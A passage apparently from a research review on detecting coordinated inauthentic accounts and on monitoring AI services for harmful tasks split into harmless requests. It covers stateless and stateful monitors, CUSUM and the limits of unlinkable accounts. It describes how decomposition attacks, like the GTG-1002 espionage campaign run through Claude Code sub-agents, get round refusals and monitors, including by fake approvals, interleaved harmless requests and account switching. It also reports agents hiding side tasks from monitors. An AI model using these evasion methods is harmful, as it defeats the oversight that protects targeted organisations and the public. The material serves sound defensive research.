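In another case the accounts did belong to covert campaigns, but the supposed links between the campaigns probably came from ordinary behaviour. Wang and colleagues had reported that thirteen states were strategically coordinating their Twitter operations with each other. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, checked this claim against control accounts, meaning ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. For retweets and replies, they scored each account's interest in another state's operation as

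(share of the account's retweets or replies that went to the operation) × (retweets or replies to the operation / original posts by the operation).

Suppose an account made 100 retweets, 20 of them from an operation with 400 original posts. Its score is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. If it had made 1,000 retweets in total, the same 20 would give only 0.001. The score is lower for very active accounts because they are likely to retweet some of the operation's posts by chance.

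On a map of total interactions, the operations of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates seemed linked to Qatar's. But their accounts did not score significantly higher than the controls, with a p-value of 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance is at work.) Pantè's team ran 197 such tests, covering interactions and several kinds of similarity, and none was significant. These results remove the evidence for the original claim, but they don't prove that the states never cooperated, and the team admits that its controls, chosen by hashtag, may sometimes be too broad or too narrow a comparison.

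### How rarity affects precision

Coordinated accounts are rare, so even a small error rate among innocent users produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are coordinated, and a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 900 coordinated accounts and 9,990 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are coordinated, is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%.

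To reach a precision of 50%, the detector could flag only 900 innocent accounts. That requires a false-positive rate of 900 / 999,000, or about 0.09%, which is about one-eleventh of the original rate. A precision of 90% would require a rate of about 0.01%. Yet the original detector would have a precision of 99% on test data in which half the accounts were coordinated.

Vargas's group tried to make their test more realistic than related studies, which had compared campaigns only with random users, who have little in common and are therefore easy to tell apart from a campaign. They used ten campaigns from Twitter's archive and four legitimate communities: members of Congress, members of Parliament, academic and professional security researchers, and randomly chosen users. The program judged each group as a whole from 42 numbers about its activity, made up of seven statistics for each of six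 networks. One network recorded who retweeted whom, and the others linked accounts that had, for example, shared the same web address within a minute of each other.

Using a week of activity at a time, the program had a precision of 98.5% and a detection rate of 98% on new activity from campaigns it had already seen, for an F1 score of 0.98. On unseen campaigns and communities, F1 fell to 0.71, with a detection rate of 88% and a precision of 60%. These figures come from a setting with five campaigns for every 15 legitimate groups. With two campaigns for every 18 legitimate groups, precision on unseen campaigns dropped to 28% and the detection rate to 72%.

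Campaigns were rarer in that last setting, but the program also had fewer of them to learn from. The false-positive rate, calculated roughly from the published averages, was between 20% and 30% in both settings, so rarity probably explains most of the fall in precision. One group in ten was still a campaign, a far higher share than a platform would face. The researchers had also sorted the accounts into groups in advance, whereas a platform would have to find the groups itself. Vargas and colleagues concluded that the program would flag too much benign activity to be practical. They recommended treating coordination as a spectrum and giving the results to human analysts as evidence.

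### Combining different kinds of evidence

Requiring two kinds of evidence can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose two detectors each have a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and their results are independent among coordinated accounts and among innocent ones. On the platform with a million accounts, both detectors would flag 810 of the coordinated accounts and only about 100 of the innocent ones, for a precision of 89%. But independence is hard to get. A singer's fans share the same links and use the same hashtags, so a detector based on links and one based on hashtags may flag the same innocent people.

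Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, combined two less closely related kinds of evidence, namely an account's hashtags and its general characteristics. They chose five weak warning signs:

- an unverified profile with no description
- an unverified profile with fewer than 100 tweets
- text that several accounts had posted more than ten times in total
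- unusual posting software
- an average of more than 100 tweets a day

Many innocent accounts show one of these signs, so the method looks for hashtags whose users show a sign unusually often. It takes the amount of data into account, so a hashtag with 100 suspicious users out of 200 ranks above a hashtag with one out of two. It keeps the 40 most suspicious hashtags and estimates the probability that each account belongs to a large, ordinary cluster or to one of three small ones. The method needs no labelled examples, but it assumes that coordinated accounts are a small minority.

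The team tested the method on five operations from China, Iran and Russia, mixed into much larger collections of ordinary tweets on four topics. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as an analyst loosens the threshold until it catches every campaign account. A random ranking would score about the share of campaign accounts in the data.

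| Topic | Share of campaign accounts | Warning signs only | Hashtags only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang, 2021 | 0.30% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Hong Kong, 2020 | 0.21% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| Biden and Trump, 2020 | 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Black Lives Matter, 2016 | 0.17% | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The shares of campaign accounts are close to the hypothetical platform's 0.1%, so this test is much harder than most. The combined method beat a random ranking by a factor of 76 to 580. It also did much better than two existing unsupervised methods on all four topics, according to the version published in *EPJ Data Science* (2025).

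The factor of 76 is for Black Lives Matter, where the score was still only 0.13, so an analyst checking the flagged accounts would mostly find ordinary users. The warning signs were poor on that topic. Even when the team trained the same model on the correct labels, it scored 0.49, compared with 0.96 on Xinjiang. Smith and colleagues present the method as a way to shorten the list of accounts people must inspect, and the results support that more modest use.

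### Building a chance baseline

An analyst can also estimate how similar two accounts would be if they were acting independently, which depends heavily on how active they are. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) do this by shuffling data. They start with a list that has one row for each time an account used an item, such as a hashtag, link or reposted tweet. They then shuffle only the column of items. Each account is as active as before and each item as popular, but any connection between particular accounts and items is accidental.

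The analyst measures the similarity of two accounts in the shuffled data, repeats this many times, and counts how often it is at least as high as in the real data. The p-value of the pair is

(1 + number of shuffles with at least the real similarity) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If 49 of 100,000 shuffles produce a similarity at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 50 / 100,001, or about 0.0005. Full shuffling was too slow for Silva's team, so they approximated it by drawing random items for accounts with each level of activity. *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers* builds its baseline from a mathematical model of all possible networks that is as random as possible while keeping each account's and item's number of connections fixed.

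In data from a Cuban operation, Silva's team found two pairs of accounts with nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, but the more active pair had one above 0.9, meaning it was less similar than most equally active pairs would be by chance. The typical chance similarity was about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used ten hashtags and above 0.9 for two that had each used 500, so no single similarity threshold could be right for both.

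A percentile cutoff has the same defect. Pacheco's group, for example, kept the top 0.5% of links. If every pair in a set of 1,000 accounts is linked, there are 499,500 links, and that rule keeps about 2,500 of them, however many pairs are coordinated. If 10,000 pairs were coordinated, it would discard at least three-quarters of them.

With a chance baseline, the analyst can set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms to accept. Among those 499,500 pairs, a p-value cutoff of 0.01 would flag about 5,000 by chance. A cautious analyst who wants at most a 5% risk of even one false alarm could use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk by the number of tests and gives a cutoff of about 0.0000001. But 100,000 draws cannot produce a p-value below about 0.00001, so this analyst would need many more draws or several signals for each pair. Silva's team multiplied the p-values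 across signals and partners and used the result only to rank accounts, without correcting for the number of tests.

The best version had an average AUROC of about 0.75 across nine operations. It ranked the accounts in a Venezuelan operation almost perfectly, but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, where the campaign accounts looked less coordinated than the controls. The test also excluded accounts with too little activity, which removed about half of the campaign accounts.

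Shuffling controls for activity and popularity, but not for shared interests. It treats a football fan as no more likely than a gardener to share a match report, so two football fans can look suspiciously alike. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a campaign can distort the baseline by making its own hashtags popular. Comparing accounts with ordinary users who discuss the same topics, as Pantè's study does, solves part of the problem.

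### Different baselines, different verdicts

Timing also needs a baseline, and there are several reasonable ways to build one. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, compared four of them on 26 labelled operations and seven types of action, such as replying to a post or using a hashtag. Each baseline kept the record of who acted on what and redrew only the times. They then used statistical theory to predict whether the campaign would be easy to detect. The table shows how often they predicted that it would be, counting each type of action in each operation as one case.

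| How the baseline redraws the times | Cases predicted to be easy |
|---|---|
| At random over the whole period of that type of action | 84% |
| At random within the account's own active period | 81% |
| According to the account's usual hours on that day of the week | 54% |
| From the times at which any account acted on the same item | 36% |

If the baseline assumes random times, almost any two people in the same time zone look coordinated. The last baseline allows for people who react to the same viral post, but it can also make a campaign whose accounts all acted together look innocent. It also often failed because the data included only a sample of ordinary users, so many items had just two users and redrawing the times could not show anything unusual. An analyst therefore has to decide which innocent explanations to allow for before the data can show any coordination.

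The team also tested whether a tight cluster of accounts is evidence of a campaign. With the baseline that used each account's usual hours, theory predicted that detection was impossible in 51 cases. A search for dense groups still found a significantly dense one in 47 of these, but the typical group contained almost none of the campaign's accounts. When the team combined all seven types of action, the groups' median precision was between 4% and 22%, depending on the baseline, so most members were ordinary users.

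The size of a campaign matters as well. Iannucci's team scored each pair of accounts as −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero if only chance is at work. For small groups in a large population, a practical test can detect k coordinated accounts among n when their average score exceeds

√n / (k − 1).

Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 101 needs an average score above 1, or a typical p-value of about 0.14. That is far too weak to incriminate any single pair, but the evidence adds up across the group's 5,050 pairs. A group of 11 needs an average score above 10, or a typical p-value of about 0.00002. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent apart from the coordination. Real data violates this assumption, as the dense groups of ordinary users show.

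### Who decides which accounts were coordinated

Like Luceri's team, most of these researchers took their labels from Twitter's takedowns, so their scores also leave out any campaign that Twitter missed.

Suppose a platform has 1,000 coordinated accounts and has identified 600 of them. A new detector flags 540 of those 600, 100 of the 400 unknown ones and 60 innocent accounts. Researchers would report a detection rate of 90%, when the true rate is 64%. They would also report a precision of 77% instead of 91%, because they would count the 100 newly found accounts as mistakes. Smith and colleagues recognise this second error and say their results may understate how well the method works. The first error is more worrying for a platform, because it hides the campaigns that nobody has detected.

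The labels identify the accounts in an operation but not which of them worked together, so an account that a detector doesn't flag can count as a miss even if it never coordinated with anyone in the available data.

To improve the comparison with innocent users, *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2025) pairs 26 campaigns with more than 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts that discussed similar topics at the same time. Other researchers can use these data to measure false positives among people with similar interests, but the data add no campaigns that the platform missed. Manual validation, such as the profile reading by Minici's group, doesn't fill that gap because it covers only accounts that a detector has flagged.

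Investigators can also check a group against signals that the detector did not use. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) compared coordination with propaganda, signs of automation and later suspensions. In two communities, the more coordinated accounts shared more propaganda and looked more automated, which strengthens the case against them. In another community, B60, the more coordinated accounts also looked more automated, but they shared less propaganda and Twitter suspended fewer of them. They may have been honest campaigners using software to boost their posts. Suspensions are a weak check on Twitter's own labels, because Twitter decides both.

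In *Socio-Linguistic Characteristics of Coordinated Inauthentic Accounts*, Burghardt, Rao and colleagues (2023) had no takedown list for the 2017 French presidential election, so they identified coordinated accounts by similarity alone. These made up 0.28% of accounts but posted at least 18.7% of the tweets with hashtags about the leak of Emmanuel Macron's campaign emails. This is some evidence that the method found a real operation, although very active opponents of Macron could produce the same pattern. The data were anonymous, so the researchers could not look up the accounts, and similarity could not show that they were inauthentic.

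New labelled campaigns are scarce because most platforms release little data. Pantè's, Silva's and Iannucci's teams all used the collection that Seckin's group assembled, so any type of campaign missing from Twitter's takedowns is also missing from all three studies.

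## Monitoring for harmful tasks divided into harmless requests

Platforms look for accounts that behave in suspiciously similar ways, but a provider of AI models often has to find dissimilar requests that serve one purpose. Its usual defence is a stateless monitor, which assesses each request without considering who sent it or what they sent before.

Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as honest users to ask a certain question. A monitor that blocks the question turns away about 5,000 honest users for each attacker it stops. If it allows the question, the attacker can go on to the next question in the divided task. The monitor can't separate the two groups by reading the question more carefully, because honest users send the same words.

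A combination of questions is more revealing than a single one. Suppose one account asks ten such questions, and the questions are independent among attackers and among honest users. An attacker is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as an honest user to ask all ten. The probability that the account belongs to an attacker rises from 0.01% to about 9% after ten questions and about 77% after fifteen. The evidence builds up more slowly in practice because real questions are not independent. A chemistry student, for example, asks a lot about chemistry.

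### Cash deposits and DNA orders

Banks met this problem long before AI providers did. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report, a practice known as structuring. *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, requires banks to have systems that detect such deposits even when they are made on different days or at different branches. But similar deposits do not prove intent. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the US manual for bank examiners, a bank should look into the account's history and the customer's circumstances before it concludes that someone who deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday is structuring.

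Companies that make DNA to order have a similar difficulty, because a buyer can order a dangerous sequence in fragments or from several suppliers. Kevin Esvelt reports in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that his MIT laboratory found it surprisingly easy to buy fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, even from companies that screen orders. *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024) reports that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped several fragments, and only one recognised a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Most suppliers therefore missed a pattern they could have found in their own records alone.

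### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that had divided its work among instances of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

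The group had built software around Claude that broke each attack into separate technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Claude sub-agents did the jobs, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and the software combined the results across sessions. The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

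Anthropic's only explanation of the discovery is that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than any human could type them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* credits Anthropic with combining evidence from separate sessions, but Anthropic's account doesn't show that this is how it first discovered the operation. The volume of requests may have exposed the group before anyone understood how the tasks fitted together. A group that worked more slowly would have been harder to notice.

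Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so it evidently did not know the whole group at the start. It notified affected organisations, worked with the authorities and improved its classifiers for cyber misuse. It also began building early-warning systems and new methods for investigating operations spread over many sessions. This account comes from Anthropic, which can see only how people use its own models.

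### How a stateful monitor works

The fake job applicants described earlier could spread their requests over thirty accounts. A stateful monitor first condenses every session, because comparing millions of full transcripts would take too long. It can write a short summary, such as "drafts answers for a remote programming interview", or compute an embedding, a list of numbers like those analysts use to compare the meanings of posts.

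The monitor then groups similar sessions across accounts. Thousands of honest people also prepare for programming interviews, so the thirty accounts may end up in a very large group. The monitor therefore has to pick out the sessions that already look slightly odd or that share an unusual detail.

Next, a language model reads the selected sessions side by side and judges whether they serve a harmful purpose together. It might find that eleven applicants with different names have the same employment history. A careers adviser with many clients would also produce dozens of similar sessions, but the clients' employment histories would differ.

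If the group looks harmful, the monitor escalates the case. It may refuse the next request, or pass the sessions to an investigator who can check how the accounts registered and paid. Few sessions reach the side-by-side reading, which takes far more resources than any other step.

### Measuring the gain and the chance of detection

Researchers studied the attack before they studied this defence. Jones and colleagues tested it in 2024, as did Glukhov and colleagues. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found such tests hard to interpret, because the tests used questions that leading models would have answered anyway, or answers that someone had to check by hand. Their paper, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, is a revised and retitled version of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.

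Brown's team wanted to know how much an attacker gains by dividing a task and whether a defender can notice. They measured the gain as misuse uplift:

success rate when attacking the strong model − success rate of the weak model alone.

If a weak model without safeguards can do 30% of the tasks, and an attacker who also uses the strong model can do 50%, the uplift is 20 percentage points. To leave room for uplift, the team needed questions that a weak model gets wrong, a model with safeguards refuses, and a strong model without them can answer. They generated 4,800 candidates, but only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions passed all the filters.

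When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse) raised this to 18.7%, and dividing the questions raised it to 50.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused much less often, and jailbreaks worked slightly better on it than division did. Division also gave worse results than direct questions on topics the strong model didn't refuse to discuss. Division therefore helped by avoiding refusals. The scores don't show that anyone could carry out a harmful project, since the questions were multiple-choice and the team treated an answer as correct when several strong models agreed on it.

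The team first tested detection by using Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier, to score each prompt by itself. Its AUROC was 0.71 for jailbreaks but only 0.60 for the parts of divided questions. Training the classifier on examples of the attacks raised the AUROC to 0.89 and 0.76, respectively.

The team then tried to classify users instead of prompts. Users can easily evade a monitor that reads only their latest requests by following suspicious requests with a run of harmless ones. So the team kept a buffer of up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and had a language model read them together. This raised AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small classifier, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger model. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how well the model can reason about several prompts at once.

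When attackers mixed in many harmless questions, the false-positive rate still rose considerably for every classifier. The method also requires the provider to link all of a user's requests, so an attacker who changes accounts starts with an empty buffer.

### Monitoring across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (May 2026) drops the assumption that all the requests come from one account. The team first built an attack to test against. They used capture-the-flag exercises, in which participants break into practice systems, and chose ones that a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, could not solve by itself with a standard set-up. When the weaker model supervised several instances of GPT-5.2, none of which knew the whole task, it solved 37% to 40% of the exercises.

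At modest false-positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that was split into parts within a single conversation. When the parts were spread across separate accounts, it caught about 20%, often after the attack had gone through nearly all its stages.

The team's stateful monitor first runs the same standard monitor, which gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The stateful monitor then computes an embedding of the conversation and compares it with the centre of each group, the running average of that group's embeddings. The conversation joins the group with the most similar centre, or starts a new group if that similarity is below a threshold.

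If a service has sorted a million earlier conversations into 5,000 groups, comparing a new request with the groups' centres takes 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. Regrouping all the conversations for each new request would take a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of conversations.

A second language model, the cross-context monitor, runs when the current request looks suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or when a group has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations from other sessions. To detect the second case, the system checks whether the k highest scores in the group add up to more than a threshold, and also whether k conversations exceed a minimum score. With k = 5 and a threshold of 2.5, for example, five conversations that each score 0.55 would trigger a review, although none of them would do so alone. The cross-context monitor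 then reads the most suspicious conversations alongside the current request and decides whether to refuse it. About 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

The team hid the attacks among ordinary conversations with coding and web agents, using 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. The table compares the two monitors at similar false-positive rates.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | False-positive rate | Attacks caught |
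|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 2.72% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Stateful | 2.35–3.09% | 81.1–87.2% |
| 100 | Standard | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | Stateful | 1.47% | 65.8% |

The standard monitor did much better in the second test than in the first, where it scored 20%. The two results are not directly comparable. In the second test, an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests. Grouping raised the detection rate by roughly 6 to 12 percentage points, which is useful but far from a solution.

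At a looser setting, with 100 benign conversations per harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of attacks and refused something in 4.30% of benign conversations. To catch as many attacks, the standard monitor had to refuse something in 9.01% of benign conversations. Grouping also exposed attacks sooner. The team's measure of how many harmful steps an attack completes before detection was 25.4 for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks.

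These false-positive rates are high for a large service, where attacks would be much rarer than in the test. At a rate of 1.47%, a service would wrongly refuse requests in 14,700 of every million benign conversations. The team also found that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows when benign traffic becomes very large.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see its suspicion scores and how it grouped their sessions, which real attackers could not see. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user identities.

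The team found two weaknesses. When related subtasks were described in different words, the monitor put them in neighbouring groups and took longer to review them, so the team began comparing each request with several related groups instead of one. The second weakness affected innocent users. Ambiguous conversations stayed in a group's memory too long and kept raising alarms, so the monitor now removes duplicates and passes only the most suspicious examples to the cross-context monitor.

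The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which attackers divided a task within a single conversation. It also caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which they tried to mislead the cross-context monitor with fake approvals.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which the team had not expected because these don't divide a task. People working on a jailbreak try many variants, often under new identities, and the variants are similar enough to end up in the same group. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose early and then levelled off.

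The monitor uses similar meaning to connect accounts that have nothing else in common, much as a platform uses a shared link or hashtag. It depends on the attackers' requests remaining similar enough to link. The team concedes that someone who works very hard to disguise the parts can still hide them and complete some of the task.

### Catching the harm at the right moment

A monitor that identifies a harmful conversation is still of little use if it raises the alarm after an agent has sent out stolen data. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) therefore scores when a monitor raises the alarm as well as whether it identifies the harm. The benchmark has about 6,200 conversations, some with divided tasks and some with prompt injections, which are harmful instructions hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email.

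Each harmful conversation has a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it takes the action that completes the goal. In one example, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit if its first alarm falls within the window. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and an alarm at message 71 would be too late.

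The table shows how four of the 17 monitors did on divided tasks. Gemma 4, a language model from Google, was the judge in each case, and the false-positive rate could not exceed 10%.

| What the monitor judges | AUROC | Detection rate | First alarm within the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The combined intent of the requests, from the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
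| The agent's current action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another step picked out of the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Even the monitor that read one message at a time could tell harmful conversations from benign ones fairly well. This does not contradict the case against stateless monitors, because these attackers put all the parts of a task into one conversation, where the agent eventually does something visibly harmful. None of the tests covers an attack spread over several accounts.

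Almost all the mistimed alarms came too early. The scoring explains some of this, because the second monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent acted on it. Counting alarms up to four messages early as well-timed raised the well-timed share by 14 to 27 percentage points. A provider who would rather stop an attack too soon than too late might not mind these alarms. Most of the early alarms the researchers inspected concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

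The monitors differed much more on prompt injections. The monitor that judged the intent of the requests fell to an AUROC of 0.52, little better than guessing, while the one that judged the agent's actions reached 0.985. The user in a prompt injection hasn't asked for anything harmful, so a monitor that looks for a malicious user has little to detect. Agents that collude against an innocent user would presumably evade the intent monitor for the same reason.

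However, on most of the models tested, the action-based monitors flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step. These flags might be useful to a provider looking for malicious users, but they are false positives if the aim is to find agents that have done harm.

Pramod and colleagues warn that one model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, so real conversations may be harder to monitor. The examples are also fixed, so a monitor's success on them is weak evidence that it would catch someone trying to evade it.

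### Adding up weak evidence

Showing a monitor more history may not be enough. Pramod's team cites a study by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden side task over several code submissions. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the side task, and the one that caught it tracked how suspicion was building up.

A classical statistical method for doing this is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each request, or each batch of requests, the monitor updates a running total:

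S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + evidence(t)).

The monitor adds the evidence from each new batch of requests to a score, S, and raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold. The evidence is positive if the batch looks more like an attack than ordinary use, and negative if it looks more like ordinary use. A natural measure of this evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the batch under an attack divided by its probability under ordinary use. For example, a question that attackers are twice as likely as ordinary users to ask adds ln(2), or about 0.69, to S.

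In this example, the threshold is 3:

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Total S | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

No batch scores above 1.0, so a monitor that compared each one separately with the same threshold would never raise an alarm, whereas CUSUM raises one at the eighth batch. The zero in the formula keeps the total from going negative, so an account's ordinary batches can't offset later suspicious ones. Without it, the total after eight batches would be only 2.5, and after a hundred ordinary batches, an account could do a great deal of harm before the total became positive.

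An attacker can still lower the total by placing ordinary requests between the suspicious ones. This is less effective against Brown's buffer, which keeps the most suspicious prompts however many harmless ones follow. But the buffer doesn't account for how often suspicious prompts occur, and it will contain more odd-looking prompts the more a person uses the service.

### Known and unseen patterns

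*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tested CUSUM against several other detectors on a different kind of divided task. In the simulation, a crowd of visitors explores a mock city government website to learn how it works internally. Each visitor makes only three requests, all of them valid, so the harm comes from what the visitors learn together. The defender sees the requests and responses, but not who is working with whom.

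The team ran 440 trials with between 10 and 10,000 visitors. The trials included four kinds of innocent crowd, some of which explored widely or downloaded in bulk, and seven kinds of attack. The detectors could learn from two of the attacks. The other five were variants they had not seen, such as ones where the attackers worked more slowly or made up only a fifth of the crowd.

One detector modeled ordinary traffic and the known attacks as Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and computed which fitted a new batch better. A simpler one used a weighted checklist of warning signs, such as how evenly the crowd covered the site. The "combined" CUSUM kept a running total. At each step, it added the average of three kinds of evidence and subtracted 0.5 so that small fluctuations would not accumulate.

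| Detector | Known attacks caught | Unseen attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Checklist | 94% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| CUSUM | 75% | 20.5% | 1.25% |
| Combined CUSUM | 49% | 21.5% | 0.6% |

The Gaussian detector caught all 80 attacks of the two kinds it had learned, with no false alarms in 160 innocent trials, but it caught only six of 200 unseen attacks, which did not have to resemble either kind. Testing it only on known attacks would have hidden this weakness. The two CUSUM detectors missed some of the known attacks but found about seven times as many unseen ones.

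Detection also depended heavily on the number of visitors. The combined CUSUM caught none of the attacks with 10 or 100 visitors, but it caught 60 of the 70 with 10,000. Only 20 of those 70 were of a known kind, so it caught at least 40 of the 50 unseen ones. It raised no false alarms in 40 innocent trials at that size, but with so few trials the true rate could be several per cent. A detector that accumulates weak evidence may therefore find a large operation more easily, even when its method is new, while a few accounts can finish before enough evidence builds up.

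The researchers also tried to detect the crowd's organisation directly. They drew a network linking visitors to the parts of the site they had explored, and measured features such as how neatly the visitors had divided the work. In a detector without CUSUM, adding this evidence cut the detection rate from 28.9% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to their choice of features rather than to the approach, but the result suggests that a platform's network methods may not transfer without adjustment.

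The visitors in these trials were simple scripts, and Tavakkoli and colleagues leave tests with real AI agents to future work. The detectors also received the start and end of each trial, whereas traffic on a real service is continuous.

Better detectors would not remove every difficulty, because the traffic itself sets a limit. If attacks and ordinary use are equally common, the best possible accuracy is

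½ × (1 + TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of traffic differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. At a distance of 0.2, the best detector is right 60% of the time. At a distance of 0, it can only guess, and the defender has to ask for more information about the visitors or give less away.

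## What a monitor cannot know when requests cannot be linked

A stateful monitor can stop a divided task if it can tell which requests belong together, for instance because they come from one account or resemble each other. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, published in August 2026, examines attacks whose requests cannot be linked. Its main result is that even a monitor that interprets every request perfectly may then have to either let attacks through or refuse many innocent users.

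### Linkable groups and access coalitions

A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can tell belong together, using accounts, timing, routing and similar records. An access coalition is whoever actually receives a set of answers and can combine them, whether that is one person with several accounts or several people who share what they learn. The service can see linkable groups but not access coalitions.

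If someone opens three accounts that the service can't link, a monitor will count one coalition as three separate groups. Unrelated people can also be grouped together, because many customers reach AI models through relays, companies that forward requests to the model's provider and pay the bill. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined five open-source programs for running relays in *KeyPooling*, a study of privacy leaks between customers. By default, none of the five gave each customer separate credentials at the provider, so many unrelated people may look like one customer to the provider. A monitor that added up suspicion for each credential would then combine all their requests.

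### The ideal defender

A proof about the limits of monitoring has to cover monitors that nobody has built yet, so the researchers imagined a defender with every advantage except knowing who combines the answers. This defender sees the current request and all earlier ones, knows which linkable group each belongs to, and has unlimited computing power. The researchers can also assume it knows exactly what each answer would enable the user to do. It must allow or refuse each request before the answer goes out, without seeing future requests.

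No monitor that works from the same records can outperform the ideal defender, because the ideal defender could always ignore its extra knowledge and copy that monitor's decisions. Any limit on the ideal defender therefore applies to every such monitor.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a harmful program needs three pieces of code, A, B and C. Each piece has ordinary uses and is harmless alone. Three accounts with no visible connection each ask for one piece. One person might control all three accounts and assemble the program. Or the accounts might belong to a student, a network administrator and a hobbyist who have no contact with each other and each use one piece for their own work.

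The service has the same record in both worlds, with the same words, accounts and times. A monitor bases its decisions on that record, so it makes the same decisions in both. (If it decides partly at random, we can suppose it draws the same random numbers.) If it allows all three requests, it enables the harm in the first world. If it refuses one, it stops the attacker in the first world but needlessly refuses an honest user in the second.

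A better classifier might recognise A as a component of a known harmful program, but it would do so in both worlds, because the student sends the same request as the attacker. The same applies to anything else the service computes from the record, including embeddings, summaries, draft answers and measurements of the model's internal activity. Even retraining the monitor on the record would produce the same monitor in both worlds. The missing information is where the answers went, which the record doesn't show because it happened outside the service.

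The argument shows that one record can fit both worlds, but not that they are equally likely. If three unconnected accounts almost never ask for A, B and C on the same morning by chance, the service has some reason for suspicion when it sees those requests. To prove that protection must cause wrongful refusals, the researchers make a stronger assumption, which they call role exchangeability. Under this assumption, any of the requests for a given piece is equally likely to be the attacker's, given everything the service can see.

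### What protection costs

Under that assumption, a monitor refuses a given request at the same rate whether it comes from an attacker or an innocent user. Suppose it refuses 1% of these requests, deciding each one independently. A four-part task succeeds only if the monitor allows all four parts, which happens with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%, so the monitor stops the task about 4% of the time. To stop it half the time, the monitor would have to refuse about 16% of the innocent requests for those parts.

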